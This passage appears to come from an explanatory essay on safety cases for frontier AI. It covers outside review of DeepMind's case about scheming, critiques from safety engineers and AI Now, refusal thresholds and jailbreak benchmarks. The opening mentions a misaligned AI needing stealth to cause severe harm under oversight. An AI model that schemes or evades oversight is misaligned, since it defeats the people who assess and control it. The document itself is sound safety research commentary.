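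People who wrote a safety case are poorly placed to find its defeaters. The DeepMind review took six outsiders about one day a week for three months. The company had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. (Their other example, a trading loss of more than $460 million at Knight Capital, is below the $1 billion they set as the threshold for severe harm.)

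The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails. A developer could pay outsiders to write one against claim 0 and give them access to the same evidence.

### What safety engineers criticise

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare recent safety cases for frontier AI with older practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They object that AI researchers mostly justify a finished system at deployment. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. They also criticise a safety case that claims there is no risk from new kinds of cyberattack and presents evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

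The tree above is open to the first criticism because nearly all its evidence comes from a finished system. The developer could add claims about earlier decisions. In Feakins, Habli and Morgan's weapons example, the analysis starts with dangerous information in the training data, which developers cannot remove completely. The developers then add refusal training and further safeguards, and the person responsible for the risk records which side effects they accept.

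Safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan think AI researchers combine them too casually. In the car industry, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists separate goals for functional safety, SOTIF, ethics, law and cybersecurity. Combining safety and security in one document makes sense for refusals because the same weakness can harm a carer and help a poisoner, and a repair for one can affect the other. Keeping safety and security in separate branches of that document preserves their different methods.

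Feakins, Habli and Morgan organise their example by hazardous event, with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer could likewise write one tree for overdoses and another for weapons, each with natural and adversarial branches. The two trees would repeat some claims but avoid adding individual overdoses to the expected injuries from a rare mass attack.

### The charge of borrowed vocabulary

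The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, has published a harsher criticism. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using established terms without the discipline behind them. Traditionally, society decides how much risk to tolerate, risk analysis turns that decision into a threshold, and a safety case shows that a system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to set the threshold.

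They contrast the vague claims in AI frameworks with safety integrity levels, a numerical scale from other industries. The lowest level allows a safety function to fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would be at the top of the lowest level, and it would do worse under attack.

Part of this charge can be answered. Clymer and colleagues set a numerical threshold before they gather evidence, as Khlaaf and West say a developer should. *Safety Cases* (2024), one of the papers that Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise, lists sixteen possible arguments and acknowledges that none has full marks for practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems, so some AI researchers are open about how far their arguments fall short. The AI Now paper is also mainly about military systems, which already have established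 standards.

The reply does not settle who should choose the threshold. Clymer and colleagues let the developer convert its own risk levels into numbers, and the limit of 25 injuries in the example has no better authority than that. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. On that view, a developer can calculate what it would take to stay below 25 injuries, but someone accountable to the public should decide whether 25 is acceptable.

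### What developers have published

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reported that frontier developers do not make component safety cases available. A component case would cover the general model, and a customer such as a hospital could use it in a case for its own product. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether a developer uses something like the combined tree internally. DeepMind did publish its scheming case, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

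Frontier AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, so a regulator that wanted to require a combined case would have little to refer to. Benchmarks could supply some of the evidence for such a case. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is the latest stage of a programme that uses paired evaluations to measure how well models withstand jailbreaks. Such results can help a developer compare versions of a model, but they do not measure how often natural conditions occur or how long an attacker needs, so they cannot support claim 1.2 or 2.1 by themselves.

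The person who approves a release must also understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers show that they do by explaining the argument, reasoning from it, predicting the effects of a change, and challenging and revising it. They devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet shown that the tests measure understanding. For the refusal case, an examiner could ask what happens if evasion time halves. The decision-maker should be able to work out that long projects would then add 19 injuries, and that the total could reach 34 even if every other claim held.
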